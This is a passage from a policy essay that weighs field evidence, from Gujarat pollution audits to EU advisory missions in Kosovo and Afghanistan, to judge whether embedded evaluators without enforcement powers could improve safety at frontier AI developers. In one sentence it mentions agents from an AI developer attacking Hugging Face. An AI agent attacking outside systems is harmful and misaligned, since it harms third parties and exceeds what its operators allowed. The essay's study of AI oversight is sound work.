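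The most heavily polluting plants made nearly all the reductions, and they were also the most likely to be punished severely if an auditor reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspections found pollution above the limit but less than 1.5 times the limit, it took severe action, such as threatening closure or having the electricity cut off, in fewer than 10% of cases. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. About one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once in the year before the trial. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore expect little punishment even if its auditor reported honestly, and most such plants did not reduce their pollution.

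The result on honesty is more relevant to embedded evaluation than the result on pollution. Auditors became more truthful because of who chose them, how they were paid and whether someone checked their work, none of which requires the power to punish a factory. But the factories probably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on better reports. If only customers and journalists had read those reports, they might have had much less effect.

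The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but this was not a randomised comparison. Central payment would probably do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. An AI developer that paid its evaluators through a common fund but still chose them would be copying only part of the reform.

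Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the new system's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that the figures rest on strong assumptions. They also suggest that assignments should last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's affairs. This probably applies to AI evaluation, because an evaluator might spend much of the first year learning how the company's systems work.

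### More visits or better-aimed ones

The regulator in Gujarat also took part in a separate trial of its own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required that the extra visits go to plants at random. Although these were official inspections backed by the regulator's powers, the plants improved their compliance only slightly.

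Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to poor targeting. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits more often went to plants that were not extreme polluters, and the regulator seldom took costly action against such plants. In a 2014 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group imposed about half as much cost on a plant as an ordinary one. Simulations in the 2018 paper suggest that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model fitted to the trial, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits achieved little.

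These results are consistent with the value of random checks in the audit trial. An auditor has a reason to report his measurements accurately if he knows that someone may repeat any of them, especially if he cannot predict which ones. Finding the worst polluter is a different task, which benefits from judgement about where to look. An embedded evaluator may need both a random sample of a company's records, to test whether its reports are honest, and the freedom to pursue whatever seems most dangerous. Doubling her team may change very little if the company chooses what she examines.

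Workplace safety inspections in the United States provide a benchmark for what outsiders achieve when they can impose penalties. Inspectors do not usually choose workplaces at random, so simple comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces are unreliable. Even with statistical adjustments, the results can be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014). California, however, selected some workplaces by lottery. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

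A larger study by the same researchers found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces in a federal programme that also chose workplaces for inspection by lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Each completed inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 injuries. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The true effect may be somewhat larger, since about 20% of the selected workplaces were never inspected and 24% of the others were inspected within the next three years.

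Inspectors with legal powers therefore did not transform the average workplace. An adviser without such powers should be expected to have a modest effect even when things go well, and a regulator may not have achieved far more. But neither study measures what the penalties contributed, because the lottery determined only which workplaces were visited. Workplaces that were not selected were subject to the same law and could still be inspected later, so both groups faced the threat of a penalty. Comparisons of advice with and without penalties have had to rely mostly on non-randomised cases.

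### Six companies instead of six hundred factories

A randomised trial of frontier AI developers would be too small to show much. Suppose six companies took part and three, chosen at random, got embedded evaluators. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if evaluators made no difference, the three companies that had them would turn out to be the three safest one time in 20. That is the strongest result the trial could produce in the evaluators' favour, and a sceptic could still reasonably attribute it to luck. With four companies, two of them with evaluators, the equivalent result would happen by chance one time in six.

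A real trial would be even weaker, because AI developers influence one another. They hire each other's staff and read each other's safety reports, and METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If an evaluator persuaded one company to repair its monitor, a competitor in the comparison group might copy the repair. The measured effect would then shrink, even though the advice had helped both companies.

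A developer could instead draw lots among its own training runs to decide which ones an evaluator examines closely, then compare how many problems its engineers fix in each group. The decoy visits in Rajasthan were similar in that every station received them, and the researchers learned a good deal by randomising the order. Randomising within a company would provide more cases, but it would miss the effect of any advice that changed the whole company's policy, because that would affect every training run alike.

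The trials also measured things that happen often and that a second person can check. An engineer can return to a factory ten days after an auditor and repeat the reading. The most serious harms from AI may be rare or may not yet have happened, so researchers would have to measure something that comes earlier, such as how quickly a company repairs a known flaw. Such measures can mislead in the same way as uptake.

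A company with expert staff may need an outsider less for technical knowledge than for an accurate account of what those staff are doing. The consultants in Mumbai could teach textile managers practices they had never heard of, but few evaluators will be able to do that at an AI developer, where the engineers know more about the technology than almost any outsider. The senior police in Rajasthan were also experts, with decades of experience, yet three of the four reforms they chose had no robust effect. Their own records showed almost complete compliance with the observer scheme and the rota, and they learned that this was wrong because researchers visited the stations and counted.

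None of these institutions faced a decision as expensive as holding back an important product while competitors released theirs. A police officer who registered a stolen phone gave up only a slightly better crime figure, and a textile firm that followed its consultants' advice made more money. The Gujarat factories bore real costs, but those that cleaned up risked losing their electricity if they refused. None of the experiments came close to testing how a very large company would treat advice that would cost it billions and that it could ignore without penalty.

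## Comparisons of advice with and without penalties in the same field

To learn what penalties add to advice, researchers have compared similar institutions that were treated differently, though not by random assignment. Only some workplace inspections end in a fine. American police departments investigated by the federal government got either a letter of advice or a court-enforceable agreement. In Cambodia, monitoring of garment factories continued while the public naming of offenders stopped and later resumed. Two researchers also compared several ways of preventing torture across 16 countries.

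Selection can distort these comparisons because authorities tend to save their strongest measures for the worst institutions. Suppose a government sends a letter of advice to a police department with 5 serious complaints a year and gets a court order against one with 50. A few years later, the first department still has 5 a year and the second has 40. Comparing the final numbers would suggest that advice works better, although only the department under the court order improved. Comparing changes instead helps, but it can overstate the court order's effect, because the worse department had more room to improve and the government may have noticed it in an unusually bad year.

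Selection will affect comparisons of AI developers too. A company that invites evaluators in may already have been more careful than its competitors. Or it may have just had an unusually bad summer, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its record would then probably improve somewhat whatever the evaluators did.

### Workplace inspections with and without fines

Emile Tompa and colleagues reviewed research on how governments enforce workplace safety in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (2016). Their search turned up 11,947 references, of which they kept 43 studies. According to the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research centre where Tompa works, the review covered evidence from 1990 to 2013 and reached separate conclusions about three kinds of visit:

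- Inspections that led to a penalty or a citation, which is a formal finding that an employer broke a rule: strong evidence that they reduce injuries.
- Inspections without penalties: moderate evidence that they have no effect on injuries.
- Consultation, in which advisers help an employer with safety: no evidence of an effect.

The grades in a review of this kind reflect how many sound studies support a conclusion and how well they agree. They do not measure the size of the effect, so there can be "strong evidence" for a small fall in injuries. "Moderate evidence" means fewer sound studies or less agreement among them. Researchers looked for a fall in injuries after inspections without penalties and mostly did not see one, so the conclusion about those inspections is still a finding. The conclusion about consultation is weaker, because a lack of evidence that it works doesn't show that it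 fails. Tompa said that more research was needed on whether consultation works when it is more comprehensive and extensive than in the studies he reviewed. An embedded evaluator who stays for a year would be closer to that untested kind of consultation.

Part of the gap between inspections with and without penalties could be due to differences between the workplaces. Inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, so a workplace that wasn't fined may have had little wrong with it and little room for its injuries to fall. Fined workplaces usually had something to fix, and fixing it might have prevented injuries even if the inspector had only pointed it out. A fair test would compare workplaces with the same violations, only some of which were fined.

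Another review, from the medical research network Cochrane, reached a much less confident conclusion about penalties. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term, and that the effect of fines and penalties is uncertain. It rated the evidence as low or very low quality. Cochrane reviewers generally mark down evidence from non-randomised studies, so the two reviews probably differ more in how much their reviewers trusted such studies than in what the studies found.

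There is also less research on penalties than the confident grade might suggest. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment* (2023), a survey of research in developed countries, found 21 studies of inspections, 12 of information, guidance and consulting, and only 5 of sanctions. It included only studies with a comparison group, or systematic reviews of such studies, and judged few of those reviews to be rigorous.

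### Letters, court orders and killings by police

American police departments provide a clearer contrast between advice and orders, because the Department of Justice issues both. The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* explains that most federal agreements with police departments rest on a 1994 law that forbids a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct. The Department of Justice usually opens an investigation after a widely publicised use of force and spends about a year on it. If it finds systematic misconduct, it can send a technical assistance letter, which recommends changes that the police are free to ignore, or negotiate a consent decree, which is a legally binding agreement to reform.

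Courts often appoint a monitor to oversee a consent decree. According to the Policing Project (2024), a centre at New York University, monitors check compliance for the court and also act as technical advisers to the police. Unlike embedded evaluators, monitors are backed by a judge who can enforce the decree.

Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, asked whether these interventions reduced the number of people who died at the hands of the police. Official figures probably miss about half of such deaths, so she used Fatal Encounters, an independent database that its organisers compile from public records, news reports and contributions from volunteers. Her data covered more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, of which 36 had experienced some federal intervention. Deaths fell by 27% in departments that the Justice Department investigated. Her results for what followed the investigation differed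 sharply:

| Measure | Legally binding | Outside monitor | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance letter | No | No | 85% increase |
| Consent decree without a monitor | Yes | No | No significant change |
| Consent decree with a monitor | Yes | Yes | 29% decrease |

The table doesn't include a monitor working with a department that has no legal duty to change, which would be the closest case to embedded evaluation. It does suggest that a binding agreement achieves little unless somebody checks on it. If Goh is right, court monitors had an effect beyond that of legal force alone.

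Goh's summary of the results gives these percentages without margins of error, which are probably wide because the 36 departments were divided among several kinds of intervention and each department has few deaths. In a city with two deaths a year, an 85% increase means fewer than two more. Chance increases in a few departments could therefore account for much of the apparent harm from letters. Goh says that the reason for the increase is unknown, but suggests that police may have seen a letter as a slap on the wrist. They may also have concluded that the danger had passed, since a letter meant that the government had chosen not to seek a decree. If so, the increase would reflect the end of that threat as much as the failure of advice.

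Some of the fall in deaths under monitored decrees might have happened anyway. Suppose a department averages 10 deaths a year and the government investigates it after a year with 14. If nothing about the department changes, the best forecast for the following year is 10, a fall of 29%. Goh's 17 years of data reduce this problem because one bad year counts for less. The departments that got letters had also been investigated, yet their deaths rose. But courts may have appointed monitors where misconduct was worst or where city leaders were most willing to reform, and either could produce a larger fall.

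George W. Bush's administration preferred letters to consent decrees, so which one a department received depended partly on who was president, and not only on how badly its officers behaved. This reduces selection bias somewhat, but it also means the letters were concentrated in the 2000s. Anything else that affected investigated departments in those years could be mistaken for an effect of the letters.

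A letter is also a limited form of advice. From 2011 the Justice Department offered more through the Collaborative Reform Initiative, in which police departments volunteered for an outside assessment and help making changes. The review of the police in Spokane, Washington, produced 42 findings and recommendations on the use of force, according to the Department of Justice. The programme still exists, and the COPS Office's *Collaborative Reform Initiative Program Fact Sheet* (2026) says that agencies get its services at their request.

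The Crime and Justice Institute, a nonprofit that works on criminal justice policy, reviewed documents and interviewed people involved with seven of the participating agencies. It concluded that the initiative could build momentum for reform by helping departments organise the work and giving them access to experts, but that taking part was not enough by itself. Its ten recommendations included clearer criteria for joining and repeated contact with police unions and local people, partly so that officers would support the changes. That concern fits the trial in Rajasthan, where station chiefs undermined reforms that their superiors had chosen. But the institute did not estimate whether killings or complaints fell, and it had no comparison group, so its assessment cannot fill the gap in Goh's table.

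Even a good estimate for police departments that volunteer would suffer from selection bias, because their chiefs probably want reform already. Departments can also leave the voluntary group when advice comes too late or does too little. In Baltimore, the assessment was only partly complete when the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division opened a pattern-or-practice investigation, according to the COPS Office's *Collaborative Reform Initiative for Technical Assistance Center*. A researcher who counted only completed voluntary reviews would leave out Baltimore and so overstate how well voluntary advice works.

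### Cambodian factories with and without publicity

Evaluators at AI developers cannot rely on courts to enforce their recommendations, but some can publish their findings. The best evidence on what publicity adds to monitoring comes from Better Factories Cambodia, a programme set up in 2001 by the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Its monitors visit clothing factories unannounced and check several hundred working conditions, including overtime pay and machine guards. They work in teams of at least two and rarely assess the same factory twice. The monitors cannot issue fines, but the Cambodian government requires exporting factories to take part.

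Until November 2006, the programme published the names of factories and their progress after the second visit. It then stopped naming them but kept sending monitors. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance* (Ang, Brown and colleagues, 2012) compares the two periods using records of 1,154 visits.

Factories improved more between their first and second visits when the programme publicly named offenders. The average share of conditions they met rose from 82.5% to 84.8% with public naming, and only from 88.3% to 88.4% without it. Average compliance across all visits was higher after naming ended (89%) than during it (83%), but factories first visited in the later period already complied more, and those that had improved earlier mostly kept their improvements.

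Ang and colleagues estimate that public naming made factories about 25 percentage points more likely to meet a condition for the first time, and the estimate was larger when they compared each factory only with itself. Nearly all the benefit came between the first and second visits. The size of the effect is less convincing than its direction, because some of the earliest factories had waited years for a second recorded visit, which gave them longer to improve. When the researchers left these factories out, the advantage at the second visit shrank from 47 points to 28, and the advantage at the third disappeared.

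No factory was named after 2006, so Ang and colleagues had no comparison group. Anything else that slowed improvement around that time could be mistaken for an effect of secrecy. They also think the early gains came partly from trade quotas that rewarded compliance, rather than from publicity alone. Of the first 119 factories, 37 have no record of a second visit, probably because they had closed. If those were the worst employers, the averages would have improved without any factory changing its practice.

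When naming ended, compliance fell among factories whose buyers had made no public commitment to good labour standards, though not to its earlier level. Ang and colleagues suggest that the threat of exposure had pushed managers to try practices that proved good for business, such as better communication with workers, and that managers kept them after the threat ended.

The programme started naming factories again in 2014, in a way that allowed a better comparison. It published every factory's record on 21 critical issues, such as whether emergency exits were unlocked and whether workers got the minimum wage. It also listed the least compliant factories, those more than two standard deviations below the average on a larger set of 52 issues. *Lights On* (Robertson, 2020) compared the published issues with the unpublished ones, and the listed factories with the rest.

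In a 2019 version of the paper, Robertson found that compliance on the 21 published issues improved by between 2.6 and 4.5 percentage points relative to other issues, depending on which other issues he used for comparison. But a relative gain may overstate the benefit. If compliance rose from 90% to 91% on published issues and fell from 85% to 83.4% on unpublished ones, this method would show a gain of 2.6 points, 1.6 of which came from the decline on unpublished issues. Robertson says that his results are consistent with factories shifting resources towards the published issues, and average compliance across all issues fell from 92% in 2014 to 89% in 2017. Publishing results on a fixed set of AI safety tests could similarly lead developers to shift resources towards those tests and away from other safety work.

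The list of the worst factories did not have the intended effect, and compliance at the listed factories fell by about 3.6 percentage points relative to the others. Selection matters here too, because the programme listed factories that were already doing badly. Many were small, and Robertson thinks they lacked the resources to improve. Poorly performing factories with a buyer that cared about its reputation had much better records than those without one, so publicity puts little pressure on a factory whose customers don't care and which can't afford repairs.

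*Transparency in Cambodia's Garment Sector*, from Better Work, the international programme that grew out of the Cambodian one, gives a more favourable example. Monitors had assessed a factory in Phnom Penh 13 times in more than ten years, but many of its violations persisted. In 2013, shortly before the findings were due to be published, the factory corrected 38 of 47 violations. Better Work chose this case to promote its policy, so it doesn't show how typical factories behaved, but it shows that a company can ignore accurate private advice for a decade and then act on it within months.

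Publicity may also have worked partly by making factories fear officials as well as customers, since Better Factories Cambodia lists strengthening the government's own enforcement among its reasons for resuming publication. The compliance measurements are also open to doubt, because workers told Human Rights Watch that managers coached them before visits and that they could not speak frankly. If fear of publicity led managers to coach workers more thoroughly, recorded compliance would have improved more than working conditions did.

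### Visits, safeguards and prosecutions in places of detention

Inspectors who visit police cells and prisons usually cannot order changes either, but the mistreatment they look for is often a crime. In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared preventive measures in 16 countries over 30 years. They scored each country on detention, prosecution, complaints and monitoring, with separate scores for law and practice. They also scored how frequent, widespread and severe torture was, and calculated how the preventive measures correlated with that score.

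Petersen's *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* reports that what police and prison staff actually did when they detained someone had the strongest link with less torture. The safeguards that mattered most apply in the first hours and days of custody, such as telling the family and giving the detainee access to an independent lawyer and doctor. Prosecuting torturers and allowing independent monitors to visit were also linked with less torture, but less strongly.

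The ranking probably understates the effect of monitors. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which funded the research, reports that many improvements in safeguards began with recommendations from monitoring bodies. If a monitor persuades a police ministry to call a lawyer within an hour of every arrest, and torture then declines, a calculation that scores visits and safeguards separately will attribute most of the decline to the lawyer. Petersen objects that Carver and Handley did not analyse how the measures affect one another and left out ill-treatment too mild to count as torture.

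Other biases could make every measure look more effective than it is. A government that no longer wants its police to torture people may admit monitors, call lawyers and prosecute offenders all at once, and torture would then fall partly because the government had changed its mind. The study also provides little evidence about the visiting bodies that countries set up under the UN's anti-torture treaty, because only two of the 16 countries had one operating at any point in the period.

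### Where the four fields agree and clash

Written rules alone achieved little in three of the four fields. Unmonitored consent decrees did not significantly change the number of deaths. Carver and Handley concluded that legal reform was only a first step towards changing what happens in detention. Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that new safety laws had no effect on injuries, though Tompa warned that many of those laws were small additions to already strong systems. Smoking bans were an exception. They sharply reduced exposure to smoke, perhaps because anyone can see whether a workplace is obeying them. Most AI safety commitments are much harder for outsiders to check, which is a reason to want evaluators inside the companies, whether or not those evaluators have any power.

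Advice without penalties had a poor record in workplace safety and policing, the two fields where researchers isolated its effect. But the advice in both fields was usually brief, so neither is a good test of an adviser who spends months inside an institution and keeps returning to the same problem.

Early visits seem to matter most. Tompa and colleagues found moderate evidence that the first inspection improved compliance far more than later ones, and in Cambodia most of the improvement came between the first and second visits. An evaluator's first few months at an AI developer may therefore produce many easy repairs, and the rate will probably fall afterwards.

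The evidence conflicts most clearly on inspections without penalties. Tompa and colleagues found that these inspections did not reduce injuries, but Cambodian factories kept most of their gains for at least a couple of years after monitoring became private. This may be partly because the researchers measured different things. A factory can meet many items on a checklist of several hundred without preventing any injuries. The Cambodian factories had also made many of their improvements under the threat of publicity, so their record is better evidence that gains can last under private monitoring than that private monitoring can produce them.

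Which factories respond to pressure also differs between the fields. In Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution. In Cambodia, the worst factories fell further behind after the programme named them. A factory can't easily ignore a threat of closure, even if its customers don't care, but a bad report matters only if someone important to the factory reads it. Frontier AI developers have more money than a small garment factory and far more people paying attention to them, so publicity should affect them more. But it may have the least effect on a developer whose customers and investors care only about how capable its models are.

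Of these cases, the Cambodian programme, during the years when it publicly named factories, most resembles an embedded evaluator with the right to publish. Both have regular access and can publicise what they find, and neither has the power to punish. But a Cambodian factory that turned the monitors away would have lost its permission to export, whereas no law requires an AI developer to let its evaluators stay.

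## Police, justice and defence missions that could only advise

Advisers the European Union sends to foreign police forces, courts and ministries also need the host's permission to stay. They typically work beside the same officials for about a year, which makes them more like embedded evaluators than factory monitors who visit and leave. Their hosts are less like AI developers, which have plenty of money and expert staff. These missions went to poor or war-damaged states, and in Afghanistan up to 80% of police staff could not read.

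The best evidence on their results comes from the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money. It examined the mission in Kosovo in *European Union Assistance to Kosovo related to the rule of law* (2012), the one in Afghanistan in *The EU police mission in Afghanistan* (2015), and two in West Africa in *Strengthening the capacity of the internal security forces in Niger and Mali* (2018). The auditors read files, visited each country, interviewed officials on both sides and compared the results with the missions' aims. They had no comparison group of similar countries without advisers, so they could not say what would have happened without the missions.

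### How the advisers worked

In Afghanistan, the advisers were mostly police officers and legal experts on loan from EU governments. They worked with senior people in the police, the interior and justice ministries, and the attorney general's office. One adviser to the head of the department that drafted criminal law helped with drafts, organised staff training and explained how other legal systems work, but could not pass laws. Another, who had no power to hire teachers, coached the commander of a police college in planning and management.

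EU governments set the mission's objectives, and the mission divided them into tasks with milestones. Each mentor wrote a plan for the official they were coaching and kept a log of their meetings. According to the European Court of Auditors, the mission's plans before 2013 contained up to 600 milestones, too many for its managers to use. The logs did not set deadlines for progress, so they showed that a mentor had met an official but not whether anything had improved.

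The meetings often strayed from the plan. Officials brought complaints, personal problems and requests for favours, or had no time to talk. Mentors probably could not avoid all of this, because an adviser who depends on an official's goodwill can't easily refuse to listen. But the mission had also chosen some of its contacts carelessly. The auditors reviewed six mentoring files, and none explained why the mission had picked that official.

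In Niger and Mali, the advisers mainly taught police, gendarmes and national guards, and helped these forces design their own courses. They also supplied equipment such as forensic kits and vehicles. In Kosovo, the head of the mission co-chaired a board with the deputy prime minister, where he could raise problems that a police adviser could not solve with a local commander.

The four missions compare as follows:

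| | Kosovo | Afghanistan | Niger | Mali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised posts | 1,950 international (2,042 until October 2010) | 400 international, from 2008 | 169, including local staff | 194, including local staff |
| Posts filled | 1,389 at the end of 2011 | 341 at the end of 2012, 235 at the end of 2014 | 72% on average | 77% on average |
| Usual length of tour | One year | 12.5 months for mentors | One to two years | One to two years |
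| Skills in short supply | Judges and prosecutors, people trained to mentor | Lawyers, people who had worked in a national ministry | French-speaking experts, staff who knew EU purchasing rules | French-speaking experts, staff who knew EU purchasing rules |
| Access | Very limited in the north | Thin outside Kabul and two other cities | Capital, and one desert town from 2016 | Capital, with mobile teams for remote regions |
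| Auditors' verdict | EU help as a whole "not sufficiently effective" | "Partly effective" | Slow progress that did not last | Slow progress that did not last |

### Advice alongside the power to judge

The Kosovo mission, EULEX, began in 2008. Some of its European judges and prosecutors handled cases in Kosovo's own courts, while other staff could only monitor, mentor and advise. EULEX later gave up most of its executive powers and moved to monitoring and advising. Comparing the two periods might seem to show what those powers had added.

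The comparison is poor because Kosovo's institutions had several more years to develop before the change, and the mission's size and priorities also changed. The audit covers only 2007 to 2011, when EULEX both held enforcement powers and gave advice, and EULEX did not record how much time its staff spent on each. A more useful comparison is between what its powers achieved in those years and what its advice achieved.

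EULEX's executive powers produced results that advice probably could not have. In their reply to the European Court of Auditors, EU officials counted more than 300 verdicts in criminal and civil cases and said EULEX had investigated and prosecuted ministers and former wartime commanders. The auditors found that local judges still could not deal with some of the most serious crimes, partly because of threats against them. Better training would not have stopped those threats.

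Political interference in Kosovo's courts remained a major problem even though the European judges had executive powers. Those powers also depended partly on laws that Kosovo could change. In 2011 its authorities initiated legislation that ended the European judges' majority in the lower chamber of a court that dealt with privatisation, although the Europeans kept their majority on appeal.

Handling cases also left EULEX's judges and prosecutors with less time to teach. The mission suspended a project to help police and prosecutors work together because prosecutors put current investigations first. Critics of executive mandates also worry that local officials may never learn to handle hard cases if foreigners do it for them. EU officials replied that most of the cases went to mixed teams, so local judges and prosecutors learned by working on them. The audit does not show which effect was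 larger. An embedded evaluator who repairs a company's monitors may likewise have less time to look for new flaws, and the company's engineers may come to rely on her.

Judicial appointments allow a more direct comparison between recommending and deciding. In Kosovo, international commissioners assessed candidates for posts as judges and prosecutors, but the local authorities made the appointments and did not appoint 31 of the people recommended. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, the council that assessed candidates also appointed them. If the commissioners in Kosovo had had that power, they would have filled those 31 posts, but 127 of the 461 posts there were still empty when the project ended, so about three-quarters of the vacancies had some other cause.

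Recommendations on corruption did worse. Kosovo's authorities accepted 14 of the 35 they received from an EU-funded project. They gave no reason for rejecting most of the other 21, though EU officials considered all of them relevant. A government plan for 2012 set aside €17,000 for five anti-corruption measures, less than the €25,000 that Kosovo's budget provided for promoting fuel-efficient driving.

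The advisers had most success with customs, even though the European Commission's customs projects cost only €2.7 million, compared with €33 million for the police and €58 million for the judiciary. The most likely reason is that the government gained from better customs. Its customs revenue rose from €527 million in 2007 to €700 million in 2010, although some of the increase may have come from growth in trade. A stronger anti-corruption agency, by contrast, could have investigated some of the people whose approval it needed. Customs may also be easier to improve than a court system, and three sectors are too few to tell which explanation is right. Still, the pattern fits the earlier evidence from Indian textile firms, whose owners profited from the advice they followed.

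### What lasted after the advisers left

The Afghan mission, EUPOL, had given about 1,400 courses to 31,000 people by late 2014. The European Court of Auditors judged its training largely successful and its mentoring and advising less so. The mission had trained Afghans to teach the courses, and the EU had paid €7.3 million for a police staff college. By the time of the audit, the Afghan authorities had largely taken over planning and running the training.

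Mentoring depended on a relationship between two people, either of whom might leave. In one Kabul police district, the commander changed five times in 18 months. At that rate, a mentor who stayed the average 12.5 months would have had to start again with a new commander three or four times. All 15 interior ministry officials the mission mentored were also replaced in quick succession, partly for political reasons. When a mentor left, the next one often arrived late, and how much the newcomer learned about the work depended on what the previous mentor chose to pass on.

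The contrast between training and mentoring is less certain than the verdict suggests. Courses are easy to count, but the mission never thoroughly evaluated its mentoring, so some of the apparent difference may be due to missing evidence. The auditors did find that mentoring had improved individual officials' skills. The number of people trained also overstates what they learned, because some Afghan trainers admitted skipping subjects such as corruption and human rights, which they called "unnecessary" or "sensitive".

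Even successful training depended on continued funding. Foreign donors provided 86% of the budget of the interior ministry and the police. The ministry had agreed to cover the running costs of two police colleges but was reluctant to give them enough money. The auditors warned that the colleges' work might not continue in the long term. The Taliban returned to power in 2021, so nobody can know how long the gains would have lasted in peacetime.

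The missions in Niger and Mali had similar trouble. The European Court of Auditors concluded that they had strengthened the security forces, though slowly, and had little success in making the results last. The host governments did not treat the reforms as their own, and the missions did too little to check whether anyone used the training and equipment. In Niger, the equipment for six projects arrived long after the courses it was meant for.

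People move between teams at AI developers too, so an evaluator who persuades one manager to take a risk seriously may have to start again when that manager changes jobs. She will probably have a more lasting effect if she leaves behind a test that the company's own engineers know how to run, provided the company keeps paying for the computers and staff the test needs.

### Empty posts and short tours

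All four missions struggled to find staff. The EU's member states decided together how large each mission would be, but each state chose how many people to lend. In 2010 and 2011 EULEX advertised 2,396 vacancies for staff on loan, and new people on loan filled only 47% of them. The European Court of Auditors reviewed ten of EULEX's selection procedures and found that 11 countries had put forward unqualified candidates in at least one.

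The mission in Niger had so few applicants that it had little room to select for quality. According to the European Court of Auditors, it published 276 posts in its ordinary rounds of recruitment and had no applicants for 33 of them and only one for each of another 71, so it could not choose between candidates for more than a third of the posts. In 2016 EU governments lowered the standard of French required for some posts. More people applied, but advisers who speak the local working language less well may also persuade fewer people.

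Short tours limited what the staff who did come could achieve. Some EULEX staff needed 12 months to become fully effective, but the usual tour was one year, so they left just as they reached that point. Member states also rarely assessed whether candidates could negotiate, teach or coach. A good detective may know how an investigation should run but be unable to persuade a foreign colleague to run it that way.

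A mission can have enough staff overall and still be short of people for important jobs. EULEX had more customs officers and more police overall than it needed, but too few judges, prosecutors and riot police. Its head could not move posts between areas without approval from EU governments. In Afghanistan, the hardest posts to fill were those for police mentors at the interior ministry, who needed experience of working in a national ministry.

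A mission can also fill a larger share of its posts by abolishing some of them. At the end of 2011, EULEX had 1,389 international staff for 1,950 authorised posts, or 71%. By August 2012 it had 188 fewer staff, but its maximum had fallen to 1,250, so the remaining 1,201 filled 96% of its posts. The smaller mission may have been better focused, but the higher percentage is not evidence of that.

The effects of vacancies depended on which posts were empty. At the beginning of 2017, about 35% of international staff posts were empty at the mission in Niger and 37% at the one in Mali. In Niger, the empty posts included those responsible for evaluation, so nobody evaluated the mission's training or projects. The mission also could not start planned work on arms and drug trafficking. In Mali, some activities were delayed, but the existing staff divided most of the extra work among themselves. Mali's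 vacancy rate was unusually high because the mission had just added 30 posts.

Danger and poor living conditions put many people off serving in Afghanistan or the Sahel. An evaluator in San Francisco faces neither, but the people evaluation organisations need could often work for an AI developer instead. If these organisations fill the easy posts first, they could end up with plenty of people to run standard tests and nobody who understands a developer's training systems.

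### Places the advisers could not reach

EULEX had very limited access to the mainly Serb north of Kosovo, where many people rejected the government in the capital, Pristina. The European Court of Auditors found that advisory projects meant for the whole of Kosovo generally had a negligible effect there. The mission therefore knew least about an area it had particular reason to examine, since the north had a reputation as a safe haven for organised crime.

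Legal powers did not solve the problem, because judges needed physical access to have influence, just as advisers did. Roadblocks kept EULEX's judges from working at the court in the divided city of Mitrovica from July 2011 to February 2012. The mission also set up a task force to investigate crime in the north, but its officers who lived there had to move south of the river.

In Afghanistan, EUPOL's access depended on other foreign forces as well as on the hosts. The United States and Turkey did not sign the agreements that EUPOL needed to work in the provinces where their forces were present. EUPOL still opened offices in up to 16 provinces, but only two of them consistently had more than ten staff. The European Court of Auditors reported that an internal EU review in 2011 called the mission's provincial work "rather poor and its impact marginal". Bruxelles2's *EUPOL Afghanistan* reports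 that the French member of parliament Philippe Meunier also complained that the mission could not get out into the field.

The Afghan offices show that permission to enter a place helps little without enough people to work there. For an embedded evaluator, where access is missing matters more than how much is missing. If a company opens 19 of its 20 training runs to her but withholds the one for its most capable model, she may miss most of the risk.

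### Aid, visas and the prospect of EU membership

Advisers who cannot give orders may still gain influence if their host wants something from the governments that sent them. EU membership is a large reward, and the EU has asked candidate countries to reform their courts and police before joining. In Kosovo, this incentive was weak because five EU members did not recognise its independence, so the government could not be confident that reform would lead to membership.

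Visa-free travel was a nearer reward, but the EU attached 95 requirements to it, and the European Court of Auditors warned that so many could weaken the incentive. Suppose a government is considering one painful anti-corruption reform and is 99% sure of meeting each of the other 94 requirements. If these are independent, its chance of meeting all 94 is only 39%. If it is 95% sure of each, the chance is below 1%. The government then has little reason to make the painful reform, because failing another requirement will probably block the reward.

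Aid conditions had similar faults. In principle, EU aid to Kosovo depended on a list of priorities that the EU had not updated since 2008 and that included 79 on the rule of law alone. The more specific conditions attached to yearly aid were mostly technical.

EULEX's only formal condition for staying was that the Kosovo authorities continue to cooperate. It attached no conditions to individual advisory projects. A threat to leave would have had limited effect anyway, because the authorities increasingly wanted to end international supervision. Such a threat would probably matter more to an AI developer that has publicly promised to host evaluators, because customers and journalists would ask why the evaluators had left.

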